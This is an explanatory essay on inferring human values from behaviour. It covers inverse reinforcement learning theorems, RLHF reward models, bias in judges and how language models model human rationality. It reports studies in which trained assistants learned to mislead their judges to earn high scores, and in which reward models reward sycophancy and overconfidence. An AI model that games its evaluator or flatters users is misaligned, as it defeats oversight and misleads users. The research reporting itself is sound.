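Suppose the woman sets a dimmer switch, and the observer infers how bright she likes the room on a scale from 0 to 1. She likes it almost dark. She chooses as the observer's model predicts, except that one time in a thousand she turns the dial to a band at full brightness so narrow that the model gives it a probability of one in a trillion. D is again about 0.02. But if the observer sees only that setting, it will conclude that she likes bright light.

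Hong and colleagues' discouraging theorem generalises this to any task with a continuous range of actions, such as the positions of a dial. For any model, any set of observed choices and any limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person whose behaviour stays within the limit but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. They pick a reward far from the one the observer would infer from those choices, then give a person with that reward sharp peaks of probability at exactly those choices. Narrowing the peaks makes the divergence as small as they like.

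The observer's estimate is then wrong by at least half the largest distance between any two possible rewards. Hong and colleagues give this bound as half the largest squared distance, but the proof supports only a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never more than half the range from the truth, and squaring that half gives a quarter. The conclusion holds with either bound.

The construction works as if an opponent had designed the person after seeing the data. The woman uses some other setting 999 times in a thousand, so an observer who watched her for a month would probably never see the peak. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. Their view is reasonable for quirks that arise by chance, but less so if someone else selects which of her choices the observer sees.

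### When small errors stay small

The encouraging theorem averages over the choices that the observer might see. If θ* is the person's real reward and θ̃ is the observer's estimate, then

average of (θ̃ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is now the average divergence over the situations the person actually meets.

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the reward θ, must curve downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Each action then has a single best-fitting reward, and the fit gets worse on either side of it. The condition rules out, for example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla but switches to vanilla because the chocolate has improved.

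The bound follows from comparing how well two rewards fit the data. The observer's estimate is the reward that fits best under its model. If the real reward is a distance d from the estimate, it gives the observed choices an average log-probability at least (c/2)d² lower. The gap can't be more than D, because the model with the real reward scores exactly D below the true probabilities on average, and no estimate can score above them. So (c/2)d² is at most D, which rearranges to the bound. Hong and colleagues assume that both the person and the model meet the condition, though with plenty of data this argument needs it only for the model.

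With D at 0.02 and c at 0.5, the average squared error is at most (2 / 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.08, so the typical error is at most 0.28. With c at 0.01, those limits rise to 4 and 2. In one of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the real reward was 3 and the observer considered values from 1 to 4. An error of 0.28 would be small on that scale, but a limit of 2 is useless because no value in that range is more than 2 away from 3.

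Low values of c arise easily. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, the curvature is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better option. With β at 1, the curvature falls to 0.01 when the options differ by 4.6 points, so people pick the better one 99% of the time. Beyond that, people behave almost the same way whether the difference is 5 points or 7, so a small flaw in the model can change the estimate a lot.

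Some ordinary tasks don't meet the condition. In an example from Hong and colleagues, someone stands in the centre of a grid of nine squares, and a step up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. An upward step therefore fits both low and high values of θ better than those in the middle, so the bound doesn't apply.

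Hong and colleagues also limit D itself for people who are more short-sighted than the observer assumes. A discount factor γ is the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If the observer assumes γ̃ and the person's real discount factor is γ*, then

D ≤ 2AR|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where A is the number of actions and R is the largest reward. The limit shrinks to zero as the two discount factors converge, but it can be far too loose to use. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is 500.

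### Mazes and moon landings

The experiments were more reassuring than these limits. In three small mazes, simulated people could head for a distant goal worth θ or stop at a nearer square worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some of them underestimated that chance, and others were short-sighted. The observer estimated θ assuming neither bias. Its error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and small divergences went with small errors.

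The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how simulated players flew. Some players misjudged how strongly the engines would push the craft, and others were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing and trained a single simulated player to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate improved steadily as its model shifted from a near-perfect player towards this imitation in a mixture of the two.

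This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the observer had only one number to infer and everyone was trying to land on the pad. Mixing in the imitation also moves the model directly towards the truth, whereas a real improvement might correct one bias and make another worse.

Larger flaws in the model of a person make the inferred values much less accurate. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases. An observer who knew the bias sometimes learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. Observers who instead assumed Boltzmann-rational choice did much worse, and this loss was much larger than the differences between biases.

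### Which flaws the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate approached the question from the other direction, asking which flaws can never do damage. They examined the three most common assumptions about how people choose: that people always choose the best action, that their choices are Boltzmann-rational, and that they maximise their reward plus a bonus for varying their actions (maximal causal entropy). The table shows how people can depart from each assumption without misleading an observer who has unlimited data.

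| Observer's assumption | If the observer needs only the best course of action | If the observer needs the full ranking of courses of action |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | No departures | Fails even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any pattern of mistakes, if every action is possible and the best one is always the most likely | A different β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some departures, with no simple description | A different weight on the bonus |

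The Boltzmann model does well in the middle column, which is a reason to use it as a shortcut. It fails for the courier who ate from the snack machine eight times in ten, because her most likely action was not the best one.

A wrong β does no harm here because it scales all the estimated values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm, but their simulated people had systematic biases, while this result holds only if all mistakes are Boltzmann noise.

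None of the three assumptions is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about where actions lead. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly right discount factor would give nearly right results, but they later proved that it might not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all courses of action in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite order. An observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

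A small error about a person's discount factor can produce a large error about her values. Suppose a woman's discount factor is 0.99, and she can borrow 990 points now and repay 1,000 one step later. The repayment is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 points to her now, so she is indifferent to the loan. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.98 values the repayment at 980 and expects her to want the loan for a gain of 10. Because she is indifferent, the observer concludes that she dislikes something about borrowing by 10 points. If everything else she cares about is worth 1 point in total, this imaginary dislike outweighs all of it. Halving the error in the discount factor still leaves a 10-point error if the loan is twice as large.

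### Why the two groups disagree

Hong and colleagues measure error as the squared distance between two rewards, so the observer's mistake about the loan is small on their measure, at 10 points where the sums involved are around 1,000. It is large on Skalse and Abate's measure because it changes which course of action looks best. They object that distance can mislead in both directions. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates a large distance without changing any decision, while rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same act are close together but lead to opposite decisions.

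Skalse and Abate's measure can make an error look worse than it is. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee 51% of the time because she very slightly prefers it. A model that is off by two percentage points could reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts this as the largest possible error, although she would hardly mind getting coffee. Skalse and Abate prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, small disturbances in behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Near-indifference is one way this happens.

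The two groups also seek different guarantees. Hong and colleagues limit the average error when a single reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the reward was a single number, so it could not contain hidden loans. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every possible reward function. They criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a unique best fit, which most real tasks don't have, and for not establishing when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

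The theorems are compatible, and together they suggest that an observer's safety depends heavily on which reward functions it considers. Skalse and Abate note that the problem with discount factors disappears if the person can get a reward from only one kind of step, because then there is no loan to misjudge. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found that when the standard models are correct, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the observer learned the reward but can lead to bad decisions in a new one.

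### Good predictions from the wrong values

Observers usually judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour, and this can favour the wrong values. Steinhardt and Evans gave an example in a 2017 essay on misspecified models. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her real goal but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off gets only 98 right. An observer who keeps the more accurate model will expect her to continue the boring task even when a quicker way to the goal appears.

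In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. An observer who assumes that she plans well apart from random errors is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the observer attributes the whole episode to random error and returns roughly to its starting estimate of how much she cares. An observer who allows that she may overvalue the present never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

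More data would help with Alice, but Steinhardt and Evans argue that it can't always help. Unlike the smoker in Evans and colleagues' earlier paper, who wanted to quit, their example Bob would keep smoking even if a completely effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. Even data on what he would do in hypothetical situations would fit the idea that he values smoking, and people who doubt that he does are relying on what they know about addiction.

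### Values and mistakes that cancel out

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Even if it knows exactly what Bob would do in every situation, at least three absurd explanations fit perfectly:

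- Bob wants nothing. His planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.
- Bob wants to do exactly what he does at each moment, and always succeeds.
- Bob wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks the worst action by his own standards.

Any reward function fits Bob's behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. Watching Bob in more situations doesn't help, because each reward function can still be paired with a planner that fits what he does there. An observer that makes no assumptions about how Bob plans also can't protect him by acting cautiously. Whatever it does for him, his behaviour fits some reward function under which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

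Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this doesn't rule out the absurd ones. Suppose the shortest way to describe Bob's behaviour is to store his real values and biases and compute what he would do. The second absurd explanation can reuse that entire program and add a short instruction that gives a reward of 1 to whatever action comes out, so it is at most slightly longer than the true explanation. Reversing Bob's values also takes only a short instruction. If Bob really pursues R with planner p, the observer can replace R with its negative and have the planner reverse it back, so the observer can't use simplicity to determine whether Bob wants something or its opposite.

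Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify what counts as a bias, which people disagree about, and exactly how strong each bias is. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number seems to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They don't prove the conjecture, but the problem remains even if the explanations are equally long. A more serious limitation is that the result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language the extra instructions are short.

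People infer what others want all the time and often agree, so the theorem doesn't make such inference impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that an AI observer needs such assumptions too, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether people's biases could be learned with only a few modest assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, including its biases, and then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour. Both versions of the method assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. One version also used 7,000 tasks in which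 the observer already knew what the person wanted. The other assumed that people plan fairly well, so it first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted the network's planning and the reward estimates together.

They tested this on simulated people in mazes, some of them short-sighted, prone to temptation, or over- or underconfident. The score was the percentage of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred rewards. The table gives averages over six kinds of people who made no random errors and the same six with random errors added.

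| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rational choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learning biases from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learning biases from a near-perfect start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases was the safest choice for an observer who didn't know what kind of person it was watching. But when the person made no random errors, an exact calculation with a slightly wrong model did better than any of the networks, because the networks only approximated planning and that did more harm than ignoring the biases. Ignoring these biases also did fairly little harm in these mazes. An observer can score well just by finding the best square, and a biased person who still ends up there reveals where it is.

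Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That holds for only some of the planners they simulated. The exact calculation scored 9% on otherwise perfect planners who made random errors, probably because it treated those errors as deliberate choices. Averaged over all the planners, it scored 72%, against 89.5% for the network that learned from known rewards. An exact model is therefore a good choice only if its particular flaws do little harm in the task at hand.

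The study also showed that a method can predict moves well while inferring the wrong values. When Shah and colleagues left out the near-perfect start, the network that learned planning and rewards together predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves in mazes with rearranged walls, more than any other method. But acting on the rewards it inferred achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact calculation predicted 26% of the moves, and acting on its inferred rewards achieved 98% of the maximum.

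More recent methods also depend on assumptions that don't come from the behaviour itself. Banerjee and colleagues' drivers and the people in Shah and colleagues' 7,000 tasks had known goals, and Horter and colleagues rely on a language model to determine what counts as a bias. Even when goals are known, biases measured in one task may not carry over to another because, as Shah and colleagues point out, people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

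Steinhardt and Evans also discuss giving more weight to decisions that people have thought about for a long time, taken advice on or tried out first. For Bob, that might mean giving more weight to what he decides after a month of talking to his doctor than to the cigarette he lights on the way out.

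## Scoring answers with a model trained on human comparisons

The comparisons that train AI assistants involve far less deliberation than a month of talks with a doctor. Someone reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A company collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a request by predicting how much people will like it. The company then trains its assistant to produce answers that score highly. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

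The reward model is the observer here, and the people who compare answers are the people observed. Training it is a form of amortized inference, which *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes as doing computation up front to answer a wide range of later questions quickly. With the lettered blocks, a thorough observer needed 800,000 search steps for each inference. If a network could do the same job in 1,000 steps after 100 million steps of training, it would save 799,000 steps each time and make up for its training after about 125 inferences. A reward model saves people's time in the same way, because they make each comparison once and the network then scores answers that nobody has compared.

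### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

r(A) is the score of answer A. The formula is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β fixed at 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 0.73, and a three-point lead raises it to 0.95.

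Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = −average of ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time. If the network scores A one point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when someone chooses A and 1.31 when someone chooses B, which averages 0.58. If it scores A three points higher, the losses are 0.05 and 3.05, which average 0.86. The average loss is smallest when A's lead is about one point.

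The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a request wouldn't change it. A high score therefore means only that people would probably choose the answer over a lower-scoring one, not that the answer is good.

### Common requests and rare ones

People also seem to store inferences and reuse them. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, asked 146 people to guess which officers in a small chain of command had taken a bribe and defected. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if his superior had defected and a 30% chance if his superior had stayed loyal. One question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what his two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general at the top, and people who had already judged the middle-ranking officer could use that judgement to answer it.

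When the easier question came first, people's answers to the harder one correlated with their earlier answers (0.28). When the easier question came second, the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people who had seen the easier question first also answered the harder one faster, relative to a similar question for which they had no earlier answer to reuse. Reusing the first answer saved time but carried any error in it into the second.

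Gershman and Goodman point out that storing every inference might take too much memory, and that it makes more sense to store frequent inferences than rare ones. Training a reward model similarly favors frequent requests, because the loss is an average and rare requests barely affect it.

Suppose 99% of comparisons are about ordinary requests, and people choose the longer answer in 70% of them. The other 1% are about emergencies, and people choose the longer answer in only 5% of those. A network that can only add one fixed bonus for length has the lowest average loss when the bonus is 0.82, which predicts that people will choose the longer answer 69% of the time. This is almost exactly right for ordinary requests and far too high for emergencies. Yet learning the exception would lower the average loss only from 0.616 to 0.607. Real networks can learn many exceptions, but learning the rarest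 ones lowers the loss least.

### One score for people who disagree

Even a reward model with unlimited capacity can misrepresent people's values if it is trained on their pooled choices. Suppose 51% of users prefer answer A by 1 point, 49% prefer answer B by 10 points, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. A is chosen 51% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. But B is better for the average user by 0.49 × 10 − 0.51 × 1 = 4.39 points.

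The model errs because it treats consistent choices as evidence of strong preferences and divided choices as evidence of weak ones, but here the choices are divided because people disagree. The model would do better if the users made mistakes. If each user followed the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, those who slightly preferred A would often choose B, while those who strongly preferred B would almost never choose A. A would then win only 37% of the time, and the model would score B higher, but only by 0.52.

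Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this problem. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who is choosing or which standard they have in mind. Their main theorem is that under hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often.

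Borda count is a voting rule with some strange properties. Suppose an assistant could use a formal, friendly or playful tone. Three out of five users rank the tones in that order. The other two rank friendly first, then playful, then formal. The table shows how often each tone wins.

| Tone | Against formal | Against friendly | Against playful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
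| Friendly | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Playful | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The model scores the friendly tone highest, although most users prefer the formal tone to either of the others. The formal tone would have scored highest if the playful tone had not been in the data. Users can also benefit from lying about their preferences. If the three users who like the formal tone claimed to prefer playful to friendly, the friendly tone's average would fall to 40% and the formal tone would come first.

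Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking still matches average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The match fails when one answer matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less, which spares most users a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

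More comparisons can't solve this. If 51% preferred A by 10 points and 49% preferred B by 1, people would make the same choices as before, but A would now be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. If people could report on a common scale how much each answer was worth to them, ordinary regression would recover that ranking.

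A model can at least detect disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the network estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, each answer gets a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Answers that divide people get a large s.

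The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which half of the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without labeling which was which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the jailbreaks. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged it by the bottom of that range did so for 13.4%. This model picked the more helpful answer to harmless requests 66.2% of the time, versus 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from using the bottom of the range, because without that step the new model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time.

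This caution makes sense when the disagreement is a sign of danger. It wouldn't settle the choice between A and B, because the comparisons fit a strong minority preference and a weak one equally well.

### Cues that accompany approval

A comparison records which answer someone chose but not why. If people prefer thorough answers, and those tend to be long, a network can predict many of their choices by scoring longer answers higher, without assessing thoroughness. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines five such style cues, including length and paragraph count.

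To find out whether a model relies on a cue, researchers change the cue and keep everything else the same. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way. To test for length bias, it used school mathematics problems with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171 words, and a wordier version of the right answer at about 477 words. A model that ignored length would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was short or long. The oldest model did no better than chance when the right answer was short, but usually preferred the right answer when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had trained them not to favour long answers, now had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

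The models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when a right answer began with an admission that the writer wasn't entirely sure. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it came with a caveat. An assistant trained on such scores is rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it is right. Changing the order of the options also shifted results by between 2% and 28%.

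Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, had some of the largest effects. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model got right on its own and added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often the model then preferred the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
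| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in written answers. In its test, each request contained a misconception and had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For many requests, public reward models gave the agreeing answers higher scores on average.

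Agreement with the user is a hard cue to unlearn because it often does indicate a good answer. If users are right four times out of five, a model that favours agreement scores answers well in most cases but badly when the user is wrong. The bias may also come from the comparisons. If the people choosing between answers like hearing that they are right, a network that fits their choices perfectly will reward flattery. A better network could remove a bias caused by a weaker network's simplifications, but it would still reproduce one that came from the comparisons.

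### Removing one cue at a time

Fein and colleagues tried to remove cues such as length from trained reward models without retraining them. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers, for wordy and concise answers, then averaged each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents length. Subtracting the activity's component along that direction makes the score depend less on length.

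They tested this by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same mathematics problem. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, while the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also reduced the penalty for doubt. But it failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

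Biases in a reward model are easier to see when it scores answers on named criteria. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that adds up ratings on such criteria, with weights learned from comparisons. An AI model made the comparisons using written principles that discourage sycophancy, but the learned weight for sycophancy was still positive. Because the researchers could see this weight, they could make it negative, which made the scores less sensitive to users' stated opinions. They could not have done this for a bias that none of the criteria described.

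Removing a cue can also shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant with a reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The table compares training with no penalty to training with the largest penalty they tried.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
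| Average confidence the assistant stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a test that used only those would have missed these problems. An assistant can raise its score by leaving out caveats, because this shortens its answers and reward models already favour confident ones. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, although a length penalty could plausibly increase it. In 14,375 answers to people whom other Reddit users had judged to be at fault, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

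Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers cannot tell from any score on a fixed set of test answers whether a correction has worked, even if they know the true value of every answer in the set. Training moves the assistant towards answers that the test set may not contain. Their proof uses four situations that look identical on the test set and differ only in the starting assistant. The correction succeeds cleanly in one, succeeds but strengthens another bias in the second, and makes the assistant worse in the other two. To tell them apart, developers have to train an assistant with and without the correction, then compare the two versions on answer quality and every other cue they are worried about.

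None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed came with this evidence. They retested one, a correction for length, and at first it seemed to work. Across all requests together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same request, four of the five reward models now gave longer answers lower scores, and in three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before the correction. Comparisons within a request matter more for training because the assistant learns which answer to give to that request.

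### Letting the model think before it scores

A reward model that scores an answer in one pass can't use more computation on a difficult case. A language model asked to compare or score answers, called a judge, can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using extra computation with a small judge of 4 billion parameters. The table gives the judge's average accuracy over four kinds of comparison.

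| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 79.1% | 1 |
| Combining several quick verdicts | 80.0% | 3 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| A written list of criteria | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| A good answer to compare with | 85.3% | 1.4, plus writing that answer |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning gave the largest gain for less than twice the computation. On safety questions, however, the list of criteria did better, with 95.3% against 87.7%. The method also needs a capable enough model. Even with reasoning, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters did worse than chance on two of the four kinds of comparison.

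Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to superficial cues. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency rose from 73.9% without reasoning to 83.5% with it. For the hardest conversations, its consistency was still only 71.9%.

A judge that weighs the value of computation would reason only when reasoning might change its verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, built a judge that works roughly this way. It first produces a quick verdict, then measures its confidence by the gap between the two answers' probabilities and by how much probability goes to words that aren't verdicts. If confidence is low by both measures, it goes on to reason.

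| Version | Average score on three tests |
|---|---|
| Quick verdicts only | 77.6 |
| Always reasons | 84.2 |
| Reasons when unsure | 84.3 |

The version that reasons only when unsure used 22.5% fewer tokens than the one that always reasons. The reduction was 39% on a test with many easy comparisons but only 6% on the most difficult test. But the confidence measures come from the quick verdict itself, so a judge that confidently favours flattery would skip the reasoning step, like the overconfident observer at the street corner.

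Developers can also put the extra effort into training. A one-pass reward model of the same size, trained on 20 million comparisons, scored 83.2 on these tests. The reasoning judge, which Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000 comparisons, scored only slightly higher. For a company that scores huge numbers of answers, the larger training set could be cheaper.

Another way to use more computation is to run a judge several times. This doesn't help an ordinary one-pass model, which returns the same score every time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria for each request, criticise the answers and score them from 1 to 10. Its criteria and scores vary between runs, and the scores are added up. The judge's overall score on several tests rose from 67.9 with one sample to 70.6 with eight,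 but only to 71.0 with 32. Adding a second network to discard poor critiques raised it to 72.8.

These gains look larger than they are because the starting point is a single sampled verdict, which includes some randomness. When the judge instead picked the most likely word at every step, a single verdict scored 69.9. Compared with that, 32 samples added only 1.1 points, or 2.9 with the second network.

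Taking the majority of repeated verdicts averages out random errors, but it strengthens a bias that all the verdicts share. If a judge prefers a flattering wrong answer 60% of the time, the majority of five independent verdicts will favor it 68% of the time.

The hardest test for a judge is to train an assistant with it, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever answers the judge scores highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a large language model in place of human raters and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. On a fixed set of answers, judges that reasoned matched the large model only slightly better than judges that didn't. The difference was much larger when the judges were used to train assistants. Assistants trained with judges that didn't reason got ever higher scores from those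 judges while their scores from the large model fell. Assistants trained with reasoning judges scored highly with the large model too.

The reasoning judges took a lot of computing power. A full training run had 1,200 steps with at least 1,024 answers each, so a judge had to produce more than 1.2 million verdicts, reasoning before each one. The researchers set aside 32 processors for the judge, as many as they used to train the assistant, and a run took about 120 hours.

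The researchers read the answers and found that the assistants had earned their high scores by learning to mislead the judges, even though the large model's instructions included a rule meant to prevent this. The tactic also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In a public test of creative writing, one small assistant beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

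## How language models infer what a particular person wants

A reward model gives an answer the same score no matter who asked for it. An assistant that can read a user's earlier choices or conversations could adapt to that user, but it first has to infer what the user prefers. Most assistants make this inference without an explicit calculation. The language model reads the history and writes an answer, so researchers can find out what it assumes about people only by testing it on cases where they already know what people chose or wanted.

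### Expecting people to choose well

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports two kinds of test on five language models from the spring of 2024. In the first, the models predicted which of two gambles people would take, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers had real choices for 9,831 such problems, each from at least 15 people. The models answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table shows how closely three models' predictions correlated with people's real choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payout.

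| Model | Real choices, no reasoning | Real choices, reasoning | Payout rule, no reasoning | Payout rule, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's own choices correlated with the payout rule at only 0.48. Reasoning brought the predictions much closer to the rule, and closer to people's choices by a much smaller amount.

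Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo seems to have ignored the probabilities in some problems, and reasoning largely corrected that. The remaining error was the assumption that people choose the gamble with the higher average payout, which they often turn down. Reasoning only made the models' predictions follow this assumption more consistently, as if β were very high. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people, its predictions were less rational and came closer to what people had chosen.

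The second test used the 47 cards on which Jern and colleagues had shown someone's choice of sweets or electric shocks. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of cards, judging which choice in each pair was stronger evidence of a preference for item X. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the students' ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks with reasoning, and at 0.65 and 0.51 without it.

GPT-4o's quick answers about sweets resembled those of one of the partial methods that Jern and colleagues had tested, which measures only how unlikely a choice was. They correlated at 0.77 with that method and at about 0.6 with full Bayesian inference. When the model reasoned first, the correlations were 0.70 and about 0.95. Because only the reasoning changed, this is good evidence that too little computation caused much of the error. The comparison doesn't show that answering at once was resource-rational,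 since nobody weighed the extra computation against the gain in accuracy.

A model's inferences can also closely match people's and still be wrong. The cards have no correct ranking, and Liu and colleagues point to earlier research in which people, too, expected others to choose more rationally than they do. A model and a person who share this assumption would both conclude that the courier who eats from the snack machine prefers it to the canteen, so a person who checked the model's conclusion against their own intuition would find nothing wrong with it.

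Liu and colleagues suggest that the assumption may come from training on books and articles whose editors have removed people's mistakes. They didn't test this.

### Whether newer models do the same

Later studies mostly look at what models choose for themselves, which is only indirect evidence of how they infer what other people want. Liu and colleagues found similar results whether a model predicted a person's choice or chose in that person's place.

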